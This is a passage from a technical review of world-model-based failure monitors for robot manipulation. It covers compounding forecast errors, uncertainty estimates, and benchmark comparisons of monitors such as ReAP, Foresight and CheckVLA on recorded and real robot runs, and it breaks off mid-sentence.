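In standard training, the model predicts each step from the true recent images. At run time, it has to continue from its own slightly wrong output, which it never encountered in training. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) describe how a bowl in a robot video model's predictions dissolves into a shapeless blob within seconds. They argue that more training of the same kind doesn't help, because it never includes imperfect past images.

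To fix this, they let the model generate up to nine clips in a row from a single real observation, so that errors build up as they would in use. The model then generates 16 alternative continuations from that point. They score each one against the recorded video and train the model to make the better ones more likely. On recordings from a large robot dataset, this reduced a standard measure of visual difference by 14% for the external cameras, and people preferred the new videos 80% of the time. These results measure visual quality, and a video can keep the bowl intact but still show the gripper holding it when the real gripper missed.

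Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured the effect of training a world model on its own predictions. The model was for a four-legged robot and predicted body and joint readings, not images. With each of ten recordings held out in turn, standard training produced 5.9 times as much error at 368 steps, or about seven seconds, as training on the model's own predictions. The factor is this large partly because the standard model had drifted so badly. In a check on two of the recordings, it did worse at this horizon than predicting the average state. At one step, standard training was slightly better, but this difference appeared only when Singh pooled many short stretches and was not consistent across recordings.

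A developer can train a model for both one-step accuracy and accuracy over a long forecast. ContactGuard's training adds the error of one-step predictions from real latents to the error of a 30-step forecast, measured at nine points, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next. The 30 steps match the horizon in use, which matters because the benefit may not last beyond the training length. *LIVE* (2026), a paper on long interactive videos, notes that earlier methods of this type slow the accumulation of errors but still degrade past that length. The decline isn't always abrupt, since Singh's model kept an advantage far past the eight steps it was trained on. But no training method changes the stretch factor of the real scene, so small errors can still change the predicted outcome of a borderline grasp.

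### Latents, single jumps and fresh starts

A model that predicts latents instead of pixels has fewer details to get wrong. For example, it doesn't have to redraw a table's texture at each step, so errors in that texture can't feed into the next prediction. Errors in the latents still compound, and they are harder to interpret because a distance between latents doesn't correspond to a fixed distance in millimetres.

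The compression can also be wrong before any prediction begins. In one of Hansen and Wang's examples, the model encoded an unfamiliar maze as a latent, but the picture decoded from it had the walls of a maze from the training data. Every later step started from the wrong maze. They found that image compressors trained on much larger datasets handled unfamiliar tasks far better than their own did, but this was no longer true after they fine-tuned theirs on 50 recordings per task. ContactGuard uses a general-purpose image encoder, which may help for the same reason.

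Another remedy is to predict the end of the chunk in one jump. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines a model that takes the current state and a sequence of actions and outputs the state after the last one. It has no intermediate predictions to feed back, so its own errors can't compound. But the single prediction is harder to make, because it has to account for everything that happens over, say, 30 steps. An error in the starting state still grows as before. A model that outputs only the final scene can also miss a hazard in between, for instance when the arm brushes a person's hand and then places the cup correctly.

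The simplest remedy is to predict only a short way ahead and update the forecast often. Each new camera image replaces the predicted state with a measured one. With $L = 1.1$ and 1 mm of new error per step, the error of a monitor that predicts at most ten steps ahead stays within 16 mm, however long the task lasts. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) gives a related result for a video model that periodically re-encodes its context. If old errors shrink at each re-encoding, the error bound depends on the time between re-encodings rather than the length of the video. A monitor has an advantage over such a model because it receives real images.

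A short forecast leaves little lead time. Ten steps at 30 per second cover a third of a second, and computing the forecast and stopping the robot use up part of that. A short forecast also can't show slow consequences, such as a cup placed so close to the edge that a later movement knocks it off. Still, a horizon well beyond the next contact may add little. Liu and colleagues found that longer horizons did not steadily improve ReAP, and Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *WorldOracle* that every video model they tested had a lower overall score for full episodes than for the first 30 seconds.

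### Estimating a forecast's own error

A monitor could tolerate bad forecasts if it could detect them. High uncertainty would then be a reason to slow the robot or call a person, even when the predicted scene looks fine.

The classic method is to train several models on the same task from different random starting points and compare their predictions. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), strong disagreement suggests that the models are extrapolating beyond their training data. Singh tested this on a released version of the four-legged robot's model, which has five predictors. Predictions with more disagreement tended to have larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at horizons up to 100 steps. However, the spread was much too small. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the spread matched the size of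 the errors.

Singh identified two causes. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. The software also feeds their average back to all five after every step, which stops them from drifting apart as the error grows. When each predictor continued from its own output, coverage rose to 33%. Multiplying the spread by a correction for each horizon brought the 68% range close to its target. However, the range that should have held 95% of errors held only 84% at 100 steps, so large errors were more common than the corrected spread implied. The ranking is useful by itself for a monitor, because a developer can use recorded runs to set an alarm threshold on disagreement, but it would be a mistake to read the spread as a distance, such as "within 5 mm".

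For video, running several models is usually too expensive. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) names computing cost as an obstacle to the method. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, instead attach a small network to a single video model. For each small region of the predicted latent, it outputs the probability $q$ that the region is within a chosen distance of the truth. One version trains with the Brier score, a squared penalty. If the region is in fact accurate with probability $p$, the expected penalty is

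$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. The network therefore does best by giving honest probabilities. Decoded into colours, they form a map of doubtful areas. In one forecast a carrot appeared out of nowhere in the gripper, and the map marked that area as uncertain.

Across the test videos, the probabilities were well calibrated on average but only weakly related to the size of the error, with correlations of −0.37 and −0.17 for two versions of the method. Most regions of a robot video, such as the table and the wall, are easy to predict, so a network can score well on calibration by getting those right, but a grasp depends on the few regions around the fingertips. The theoretical guarantee covers only conditions like those in training, but Mei and colleagues also tested 50 real runs with changed lighting, backgrounds, objects and grippers, and report that the maps still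 marked the faulty regions.

Other signals of forecast error take less compute. Hansen and Wang generate the next latent several times from different random seeds and measure how much the results vary. They also decode a predicted latent into an image, encode it again and check whether it comes back unchanged. Their third signal is how much the prediction shifts while the model is still refining it. Over 9,000 held-out simulated sequences, each signal had a rank correlation with forecast error of about 0.80 in absolute value, after adjusting for the amount of motion in the scene. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to score eight-frame clips of predicted robot video. The network's training targets combine an image-quality score with comparisons between forecasts and recordings on visual similarity, depth and motion. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) describes the whole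 area as young.

### Forecasts that are confident and wrong

Disagreement can reveal only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose five models predict that the gripper will lift a cup by 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102 mm, and in reality the gripper misses. The spread is 1.4 mm and the error is 100 mm. For any such group,

$$\text{mean squared error} = (\text{error of the average})^2 + \text{spread}^2,$$

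and the monitor can see only the last term. Separate training from different starting points helps if the models err for different reasons. It does little if they all learned from the same recordings, in which closing the gripper near a cup nearly always lifted it.

Robot datasets often have this bias, because they consist largely of successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested a released model on 484 simulated attempts that they had confirmed as failures. The model gave 79% of them a success score above 0.5, and its scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. Further training on the official data changed almost nothing. The researchers then altered the commands in successful demonstrations, executed them to see what happened, and trained the model on the results. This reduced the share of failures with a high score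 to between 30% and 43% across four repeats of the training. In the best repeat, the share of successes wrongly scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination comes mainly from missing data, which would make it detectable, since predictions should vary more where data are thin. That is plausible for an unfamiliar maze, but an approach that is 5 mm off-centre looks almost exactly like the successful approaches in the training data, so the models' predictions may differ little. Xu and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, so their results don't show whether it would have exposed the false successes.

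A monitor's developer needs to know what share of hallucinated successes an uncertainty signal would flag at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The existing tests measure errors more broadly. Singh measures them in joint readings, Mei and colleagues in all regions of the video, and Hansen and Wang in whole images. A direct test would collect failed grasps for which the forecast showed a lift, add an equal number of correctly predicted lifts, and check whether the signal separates the two groups. Until someone reports such a result, low uncertainty is weak evidence that a grasp will succeed, although high uncertainty is still a good reason to stop.

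## Recorded robot runs: does looking ahead raise the alarm earlier?

A useful forecast should let a monitor raise alarms sooner without interrupting more runs that would have succeeded. Researchers usually check this on recordings. They have a policy attempt a set of tasks many times and record the camera images, the proposed action chunks, and whether each run succeeded. They train several monitors on some of these runs and set the alarm thresholds on others. Then they replay the remaining runs through each monitor, giving it only the information it would have had at each moment.

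Replaying recorded runs allows a fair comparison because every monitor is tested on exactly the same failures, and it is practical for hundreds of runs. Liu and colleagues evaluated ReAP on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. They trained it on 300 runs, chose its settings on 50, set its thresholds on 50 successful ones and tested it on 150.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

The simplest timing measure is the normalised detection time, $D$, which is the time of the first alarm in a failed run divided by the length of the run. A missed failure counts as 1, as if the alarm had come at the end. The average of $D$ over all failed runs falls when alarms come earlier, but it also falls when the monitor catches more failures.

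Time-weighted balanced accuracy takes false alarms into account as well. It works like balanced accuracy, except that a failure caught 20% of the way through a run earns 0.8 of a point and one caught at 90% earns 0.1. With $G$ for the share of good runs that the monitor leaves alone, the score is

$$B = \frac{(1 - D) + G}{2}.$$

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that raises an alarm at the first step of every run.

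Diff-DAgger, a monitor based on the policy's own uncertainty, shows that a monitor can do well on detection time by raising alarms indiscriminately. It had the earliest detection time (0.163) of the monitors that Liu and colleagues tested with the policy $\pi_0$. But its balanced accuracy was 0.531, and its time-weighted score was 0.454, which is lower than a monitor that never raises an alarm would get. Those three figures imply that it caught 99% of the failures and interrupted 93% of the successful runs.

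A timer that ignores what the robot is doing can still score well on balanced accuracy, because failed runs often continue until a time limit while successful ones end when the task is done. The failed LIBERO-10 runs in the ReAP study last 535 steps. In *Foresight*, successful runs on the same tasks by OpenVLA, a policy used in both studies, average 287 steps. If every successful run ended before step 500, a timer that raised an alarm at that step would have perfect balanced accuracy, but its detection time would be 0.93 and its time-weighted score would be 0.53.

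To measure whether an alarm came before anything had visibly gone wrong, which neither measure shows, researchers compute the lag from the failure onset. They subtract the time of the alarm from the time of the onset and divide by the length of the run, so a positive value means the alarm came first. The average leaves out missed failures, so a monitor can score well by catching only a few easy ones. A version of SAFE that keeps a memory of the run had the best result in the comparison, leading the onset on OpenVLA by an average of 0.100 of the run's length, but it caught only about 12 of 75 failures.

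All these figures depend on the alarm threshold. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, vary the tolerated false-alarm rate from 1% to 100% and plot balanced accuracy against average alarm time. A monitor is better if its whole curve is higher and further to the left, which is harder to achieve through a lucky choice of threshold. Liu and colleagues average their results over five rates between 5% and 25%.

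### ReAP with and without its forecast

ReAP suits the question well because it monitors both the present and the predicted future, and uses the same component to score risk in each. Its monitor of the present, called the detector, starts with a fixed general-purpose image encoder. A small trained network compresses the encoder's output into a latent of 256 numbers, which a final layer turns into a risk score. After training, the developers freeze the whole detector.

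The predictor then learns to forecast the detector's latent. It takes the current latent and the planned commands, and outputs a change to add to that latent. The detector's final layer scores the forecast latent, so a given latent gets the same risk score whether it comes from a camera image or a forecast. The detector and the predictor have separate thresholds, and either can raise the alarm.

Liu and colleagues tested this design with four policies. Besides LIBERO-10, they used RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-arm tasks. Each table cell gives results for the detector alone, the predictor alone and the two together. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages using the formula above.

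| Policy and tasks | Time-weighted balanced accuracy | Failures caught | Good runs interrupted | Average alarm time in caught failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.671 / 0.683 / 0.701 | 70% / 76% / 81% | 21% / 23% / 27% | 21% / 21% / 17% |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.750 / 0.755 / 0.780 | 71% / 69% / 78% | 3% / 3% / 5% | 25% / 22% / 22% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboTwin | 0.689 / 0.695 / 0.701 | 86% / 85% / 86% | 27% / 27% / 29% | 25% / 23% / 19% |
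| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 / 0.640 / 0.651 | 58% / 60% / 66% | 7% / 8% / 11% | 44% / 40% / 39% |

The predictor beats the detector in all four settings, but only slightly. On OpenVLA the gain is 0.012, while the detector's score varies by about 0.02 between training runs. The best rival on OpenVLA, a version of SAFE without memory, scored 0.622. Most of ReAP's advantage over it therefore comes from the detector, which doesn't forecast anything. Even a detector that just averaged the image encoder's output reached 0.635.

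The predictor raises the alarm little or no earlier than the detector. On OpenVLA, each raised the alarm 21% of the way through the failures it caught. The predictor's average detection time is lower (0.406, against 0.450 for the detector) because it caught more failures. In the other three settings, its alarms came two to three percentage points earlier, or about 15 steps on $\pi_0$. This comparison is rough, since the two didn't catch exactly the same failures.

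Using both parts brings a clearer gain. In the earlier OpenVLA test with a 15% limit for each part, the predictor added seven false alarms but caught 17 failures that the detector missed. On $\pi_0$, it caught four more failures and added one false alarm. The detector caught four failures on OpenVLA and nine on $\pi_0$ that the predictor missed. In the examples Liu and colleagues show, the failures that only the detector caught are easy to see, such as an object that has already tipped over. The failures that only the predictor caught include a gripper that turned too far while grasping.

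Some of this gain might come from having a second chance to raise an alarm. Adding a second detector trained from a different random starting point would also catch more failures, as would lowering a single detector's threshold. A fairer test would be to lower the detector's threshold until it interrupts 27% of good OpenVLA runs, as the combined monitor does, and then compare alarm times.

### Did the alarms come before the failure?

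On average, ReAP's alarms came before the failure onset by 8.1% of the run on OpenVLA and 4.5% on $\pi_0$, or about 43 and 24 steps in runs of 535 steps. Most other methods with similar or better balanced accuracy raised their alarms after the onset. On $\pi_0$, for example, the version of SAFE without memory caught about 51 of 60 failures, compared with about 47 for ReAP, but its alarms lagged the onset by 1.9% of the run.

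ReAP's smaller lead on $\pi_0$ is more convincing than its larger lead on OpenVLA. It interrupted more than a quarter of the good OpenVLA runs, so some of its alarms in failed runs were probably unrelated to the coming failure, yet they still count as early warnings. On $\pi_0$ it interrupted fewer than 5% of good runs, so chance alarms could explain much less of the lead.

A VLM, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the onsets by looking first at images taken every 25 steps, then at more closely spaced images around its first estimate. Based on the published figures, the average onset was about 25% of the way through the run for the OpenVLA failures that ReAP detected. Park and colleagues, whose labelling prompt Liu's team adapted, used GPT-5.2 to label OpenVLA failures on the same benchmark, and the average was 40%. Part of this gap may reflect real differences between the recordings, but the gap is almost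 twice as large as ReAP's lead on OpenVLA, so the choice of labeller could matter more than the choice of monitor. If Qwen placed the onsets too early, ReAP's true lead is longer than reported.

The published lead times are for the detector and the predictor together. The detector alone raised its alarms 21% of the way through the failed OpenVLA runs it caught, which is probably also before the average failure onset. It can do this without a forecast by recognising situations in which the policy tends to fail later, or signs of trouble that the VLM missed.

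### Where ReAP's extra warning comes from

OpenVLA outputs one command at a time, so with this policy ReAP forecasts only one step ahead and can't predict an event 43 steps away. The warning must come from the judge, which has learned from failed runs what tends to precede failure. The predictor is better understood here as a way to include the planned command in the risk score.

With $\pi_0$, which plans further ahead, Liu and colleagues could vary the horizon. The scores are for the predictor alone.

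| Horizon (steps) | Time-weighted balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 | 0.464 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.464 |
| 10 | 0.755 | 0.461 |
| 20 | 0.736 | 0.475 |
| 30 | 0.736 | 0.479 |

Extending the forecast from 1 step to 30 made detection slightly later. If the forecast itself supplied the warning, the extension could have brought the alarm forward by up to 29 steps, or 5% of the run, but prediction errors that grow with the horizon may have cancelled this benefit. A 10-step forecast did better than a 1-step forecast by about as much as results varied between repeats.

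The predictor does use the planned actions, and getting the wrong ones is worse than having none. Replacing them with a chunk from another run lowered the predictor's time-weighted score on OpenVLA to 0.618, below the detector's 0.671, and raised the error in its predicted latents by 13%.

In another test, the researchers retrained the predictor with every command set to zero. Its score dropped from 0.683 to 0.520, but this exaggerates the value of the actions. A predictor without useful commands could still forecast no change, and the detector's final layer would then give the same scores as for the current image, which are good enough for 0.671. The retrained predictor must have learned something worse than that. The gap between 0.671 and 0.683 is a better estimate of what the actions add.

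Training the predictor only to match the future latent, and not on risk, gave a similarly puzzling result. This is the purest form of forecasting and then judging, and it scored 0.493, slightly worse than never raising an alarm. The risk-only variant did far better, and training on both did best. Even if the prediction error looks small on average across 256 numbers, it may be large in the few directions that affect the judge's output. In ReAP, at least, forecasting helps when added to a risk classifier but doesn't replace it.

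The labels affected detection time far more than the forecast did. When Liu and colleagues replaced ReAP's gradually rising labels with a 1 at every moment of a failed run, detection time rose from 0.450 to 0.946, and the time-weighted score fell to 0.465. The flat labels mark the opening moments of a failed run as dangerous, even though those moments look just like the start of a good run. Switching to gradual labels cut detection time by about 0.50, and adding the planned action and a forecast cut it by another 0.04.

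### New tasks, other policies and real arms

ReAP does much worse on tasks it hasn't trained on. Liu and colleagues trained it on seven of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three, using OpenVLA. Its time-weighted score was 0.568 and its balanced accuracy 0.677, compared with 0.701 and 0.770 when trained on all ten. The scores fell even though the thresholds were set on successful runs of the new tasks, which a developer may not have. The best rival scored 0.556, but the difference is negligible because ReAP's result varied by 0.064 between repeats.

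Not every monitor loses this much on new tasks. Park and colleagues built one that uses the policy's internal features and makes no forecast. Its training compares the most suspicious moment of a failed run with that of a good run, so it doesn't have to treat every moment of a failure as bad. On unfamiliar LIBERO-10 tasks with OpenVLA, the monitor scored 0.663 with time weighting and 0.834 without, about the same as on familiar tasks.

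Those figures don't prove that it is better than ReAP, because the two studies used different recordings, held-out tasks and false-alarm rates. The version of SAFE without memory, which both studies tested, had a balanced accuracy of 0.775 on unfamiliar tasks in one study and 0.653 in the other. To compare the two monitors directly, someone would have to replay the same runs through both.

Changing the policy lowers ReAP's score less, because ReAP needs only images and planned actions. When trained on OpenVLA's runs and tested on those of $\pi_0$, it scored 0.746, compared with 0.780 after training on $\pi_0$ itself. When trained on $\pi_0$ and tested on OpenVLA, it scored 0.629, compared with 0.701 after training on OpenVLA itself.

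Liu and colleagues also ran ReAP on a pair of real robot arms with three cameras. The $\pi_{0.5}$ policy folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, with 40 test runs per task. The table gives time-weighted balanced accuracy, with plain balanced accuracy in brackets.

| Task | Policy's success rate | ReAP | Best rival by time-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 60% | 0.603 (0.713) | 0.624 (0.688) |
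| Stacking plates | 75% | 0.818 (0.900) | 0.801 (0.892) |
| Picking up cubes | 50% | 0.718 (0.800) | 0.668 (0.800) |

The samples are small. The policy failed only ten times at stacking plates, so catching one more failure would raise balanced accuracy by five percentage points. The real-robot results cover only the complete monitor, so they don't show whether the forecast helped. The predictor took only 14 milliseconds on top of the policy's 67.

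### *Foresight* and runs of thousands of steps

Forecasts might be more useful in long tasks, where a small mistake can cause a failure much later. *Foresight* tests this on four household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark for robots that move around a home. In one, the robot must take four mousetraps out of a bathroom cabinet and set them on the floor. Successful runs average 8,557 steps.

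The world model is V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts latents from images and planned actions. Its image encoder has about a billion parameters and stays fixed, while the developers retrain the predictor on runs from each benchmark. At each check, the model takes eight frames and the proposed chunk of actions and forecasts a latent of 1,408 numbers. A small transformer then computes a failure score from all the forecasts made so far in the run.

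On the household tasks, *Foresight* reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The next best monitor, the version of SAFE with memory, reached 0.64. This gap depends partly on the thresholds, because the developers chose the false-alarm rate that gave each monitor its best balanced accuracy, which was 10% for SAFE and 20% for *Foresight*. The AUC, which needs no threshold, was closer, at 0.76 for *Foresight* and 0.72 for SAFE. On LIBERO-10, which the paper calls LIBERO-Long, *Foresight* had the higher balanced accuracy, 0.94 to 0.88, but the lower AUC, 0.89 to 0.91.

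Memory of the run seems to matter at least as much as the forecasts. When the developers replaced the transformer with a simple network that evaluates each forecast separately, balanced accuracy on the household tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.56, well below SAFE. The short horizon may explain the drop, since the policy plans at most 30 steps at a time, about 0.4% of an average successful run. A forecast that short can show that the robot is about to miss a hot dog in the refrigerator, but not that the microwave will be empty several thousand steps later. A network with memory can connect the two events.

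The developers tested what the forecast adds by giving the same judge the latent of the current images instead. They made this comparison on LIBERO-10 and on a set of stacking and packing tasks, but not on BEHAVIOR-1K, where their advantage was largest. That advantage could therefore come from the large video-trained encoder, the judge's memory or the forecast.

The study also reports no alarm times, so it doesn't show whether looking ahead raises the alarm earlier. The transformer receives the position of each forecast in the run, so it can learn how long successful runs normally take. Some of its correct alarms could therefore come late, because a run has gone on too long. The published examples include alarms before the end of failed runs, but a few examples don't show how early the alarms come on average.

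A comparison of two world models supports forecasting latents instead of video. On LIBERO-10, the transformer had an AUC of 0.89 with V-JEPA 2-AC and 0.84 with Cosmos-Predict2.5, which generates video. However, the developers averaged the video model's output down to 16 numbers, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

On real arms, *Foresight* had the best AUC for three of four combinations of robot and policy, with values from 0.87 to 0.93. Its monitors transferred well between policies in only one direction. A monitor trained on runs of $\pi_{0.5}$ had an AUC of 0.94 on runs of ACT, a simpler policy, but one trained on ACT had an AUC of only 0.56 on $\pi_{0.5}$, little better than chance. The developers attribute this to $\pi_{0.5}$ sometimes recovering from mistakes. If it misses a toy lion, for example, it may pick up a banana first and then go back for the lion. A monitor trained only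 on a policy that never goes back could misclassify this as a failure.

### Learning to predict without forecasting at run time

A monitor may also benefit from a world model's training even if it makes no forecasts when it runs. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trained the image encoder of a VLM on 25 hours of robot recordings. One training task was to predict the features of future images from current images and the robot's commands. The researchers then discarded the predictor. The finished monitor uses recent camera images to report the phase of the task, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete.

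They compared it with the same VLM without this preparation, training both on the same labelled runs. They measured performance on failures by average precision, which is high when a monitor gives failures higher scores than normal moments.

| Labelled runs | Measure | With predictive training | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Phase accuracy | 93.1% | 86.8% |
| 52 | Average precision for failures | 45.9% | 46.4% |
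| 100 | Phase accuracy | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| 100 | Average precision for failures | 72.0% | 61.0% |

Predictive training helped phase recognition most when labels were scarce, as one would expect if it partly replaces labels. For failures, by contrast, it gave no benefit at 52 runs and a clear one at 100. A likely reason is that robot recordings are biased towards successful runs. An encoder can learn from these what packing or sorting looks like, but it still needs enough labelled failures to learn what a failure looks like.

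The monitor with predictive training also has extra network parts, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training. Each result averages only two repeats. Ajith and colleagues didn't test a version that keeps the predicting part at run time, which would show whether forecasting during a run adds anything beyond the training.

### After the alarm

In a replay, the robot can't react to an alarm. An alarm counts as a success if the run later failed, but the recording can't show whether the robot could have backed away and tried again, whether the failure was already unavoidable, or whether stopping would have caused a drop. An alarm in a good run counts as an error, although a short pause might have taken only a few seconds. The real-robot tests of ReAP have the same limitation. The monitor ran live, but the system only recorded its alarms so that all monitors could be compared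 on identical runs.

An early alarm matters because a robot that stops only after a failure and then continues with the same policy has almost no chance of completing the task. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 2,000 situations in which simulated robots had failed without deliberate disturbance, and tested whether six policies could still complete the task. On the largest group of tasks, the average success rate was 26.2% for the stage before the failure and 0.3% for the stage after it.

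Even before the failure, though, about three in four attempts went wrong. An early alarm helps little if the robot then hands control back to the policy that was about to fail, so the robot needs a better response ready. In live trials by Ajith and colleagues, the robot used recovery routines prepared in advance. On a real two-arm robot packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures and the robot recovered from 13, completing 35 of 40 trials. In a simulated tool-sorting task, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures and the robot recovered from all 11, completing 39 of 40 trials. The monitor triggered no needless recoveries in either task. These recoveries started after the monitor recognised a failure in the camera images, so they show the value of a good response but not of an earlier warning.

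## Recorded robot runs: alarms when events depart from the forecast

ReAP and *Foresight* raise an alarm if the predicted future looks bad. A monitor can also compare its forecast with what the cameras then record, and raise an alarm if the two differ. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup, and the world model predicts that half a second later the cup will be 10 cm further along and still upright. If the new image shows the cup tilting, something has gone wrong, and the monitor can detect this without any earlier examples of falling cups.

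### Measuring the gap

The basic score is the distance between the predicted latent and the latent of the image that actually arrives. The raw distance means little, because every forecast is slightly wrong and longer forecasts are usually more wrong. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, therefore compare it with its normal size. Let $\hat{z}_t$ be the latent that the world model predicted $\ell$ steps earlier for time $t$, and $z_t$ the observed one. The scaled gap is

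$$g_t = \frac{d(\hat{z}_t, z_t) - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $d$ is the distance, and $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are its mean and standard deviation in successful runs for forecasts of that length.

Suppose the distance in successful runs averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02 for one-step forecasts, and 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.06 for five-step forecasts. A distance of 0.28 then scores (0.28 − 0.10)/0.02 = 9 for a one-step forecast, which is a strong reason for an alarm, but only 0.5 for a five-step forecast, which is ordinary prediction error.

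Comparing latents instead of pixels avoids many false alarms. *Worth Remembering* (2026), a paper on robot memory, gives the example of leaves rustling in the wind, which always produce a high pixel error although nothing unusual is happening.

This method needs no labelled failures, because successful runs are enough to train the world model and to set the normal range and the alarm threshold. CheckVLA, however, uses labelled failures to train a small classifier, which takes the recent scores as input and looks for lasting or growing gaps between forecast and events. It adds this step because ordinary contact or a hidden object can cause a brief gap.

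### How early the alarm can come

A monitor can measure the gap between the forecast and the actual images only once the predicted moment has arrived. The score stays normal while the images match the forecast, so the alarm can't come before the first visible deviation. It can come before the final failure if the failure takes time to develop.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CheckVLA timeline in which the policy issues 50 commands at ten per second and receives no new image until they run out. The object slips in the gripper at step 15, the score crosses its threshold at step 20, and corrected commands begin at step 23. Without the monitor, the policy would not receive an image of the slip until step 50.

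Early gaps between forecast and observation also weakly predict whether a run will fail. The policy in *JEPA Policy* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the latent of the image 0.2 seconds ahead along with each action chunk. The researchers computed the typical gap over the first five chunks, or about two seconds, in 5,200 simulated runs. Failed runs tended to have larger gaps on all eight tasks, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.75. Even an AUC of 0.75 is too low for a reliable alarm, although the measurement used only the start of each run.

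Some failures produce no gap between the forecast and the observed image. If the planned commands will close the gripper beside the cup, an accurate action-conditioned model predicts the miss, so the monitor raises no alarm when it happens. A judge that looked at the forecast would have caught this failure. A world model biased towards success instead predicts a lifted cup, which misleads such a judge but creates a large gap when the gripper lifts nothing. The two kinds of monitor should therefore miss different failures, and a more accurate world model doesn't always make the gap a better alarm.

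### Dropped cables: the gap compared with the model's uncertainty

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tested the gap between forecast and events on a real two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. A technician, not a learned policy, controlled the robot remotely in the recordings. Runs lasted between 18 seconds and three minutes. In the main type of failure, the robot dropped the cable while trying to plug it in.

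Ward and colleagues' world model works on latents from the Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained image compressor from NVIDIA. From recent gripper-camera images, joint readings and motor commands, it predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent. They trained and validated it on 83 successful runs and no failed ones.

The model provides two scores, the prediction gap and the model's uncertainty. The uncertainty score is the average of the predicted standard deviations and is available before the next image arrives. The researchers smoothed each score over time and set a constant conformal threshold with a false-alarm limit of 15%. The table compares these two scores with three that involve no forecast.

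| Score | Good runs left alone | Failures caught | All runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction gap | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Likelihood of the latent, learned from good runs (logpZO) | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Similarity to latents from good runs | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Image reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

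Ward and colleagues write that both of their scores outperform the existing methods, but one of them, the gap, came slightly below logpZO. The order of the top three is uncertain because the test used seven good runs and nine failures, so a single failure changes the share detected by 11 percentage points. The share of good runs that raised no alarm also varied widely with the choice of runs for setting the threshold. The method's clearer advantage over logpZO is its smaller size, with about 570,000 trainable parameters compared with about 10 million.

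The researchers suggest that uncertainty did better because a forecast can match the next image by luck even when the situation is unfamiliar. Uncertainty may also give earlier warning. In one example, the robot pulled at a cable that was already plugged in, and uncertainty rose rapidly while the grippers still visibly held the cable, before the robot dropped it. However, uncertainty also rose during three grasp attempts that the robot broke off without failure, probably because such attempts were rare in the training data. The study gives no lead times across runs, so this example shows only that an early warning is possible.

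### Timing against a human observer

Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) measured timing in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*. In their task, an operator points a robot's camera at an industrial gauge. The run fails if something hides the gauge or the angle is too wide for an accurate reading. Glare, shadows and blur count as anomalies, because they prevent a reading but don't produce a false one.

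The researchers trained one world model on 14 videos of successful runs and another on 14 videos of failures. If only the first model predicts a new video well, the system classifies the run as a success. If only the second does, the system classifies it as a known failure, and if neither does, as an anomaly. This version needs labelled failures, but it lets the robot choose a suitable response, such as zooming in on a blurry gauge or returning later to a hidden one.

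Ho and colleagues compared seven scores and judged the prediction gap in latents the most reliable. With thresholds set at the 90% level of the calibration videos, this score correctly classified about 91% of each type of video in a test set of 135. Pixel reconstruction error correctly classified only 40% to 49%.

In clips of about ten seconds, the gap crossed its threshold on average 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a person recognised what kind of video it was. This is compatible with the limit on timing, because a person may take longer to be sure than the gap takes to cross a threshold. The researchers measured these times with the threshold at the 95% level, where accuracy was only 76% to 89%. The 90% setting was more accurate, and its lead is probably no shorter, because a lower threshold is never crossed later than a higher one.

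An early crossing isn't always evidence of foresight, though. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a latent lies from typical ones, raised an alarm up to nine seconds before the person did. That is almost at the start of a ten-second clip, so the alarm probably reflects the general look of the recording more than a developing failure. Ho and colleagues suspect overfitting.

When the system ran live on a four-legged Spot robot, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays. That is acceptable for checking a gauge but too slow to catch a slipping cup.

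### Failure, new scene or poor forecaster

A large gap between the forecast and what happened can mean that the robot is failing, that the scene is new but harmless, or that the world model predicts this kind of scene badly. The model's uncertainty is ambiguous too. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, Ward and colleagues found that the uncertainty rose when they reduced the friction, but also when they recoloured the block. They warn that a new background colour could cause false alarms.

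Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, reduce such alarms by considering where a change occurs and how long it lasts. Their score is a likelihood. The world model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number $z$ in the latent, and the score averages

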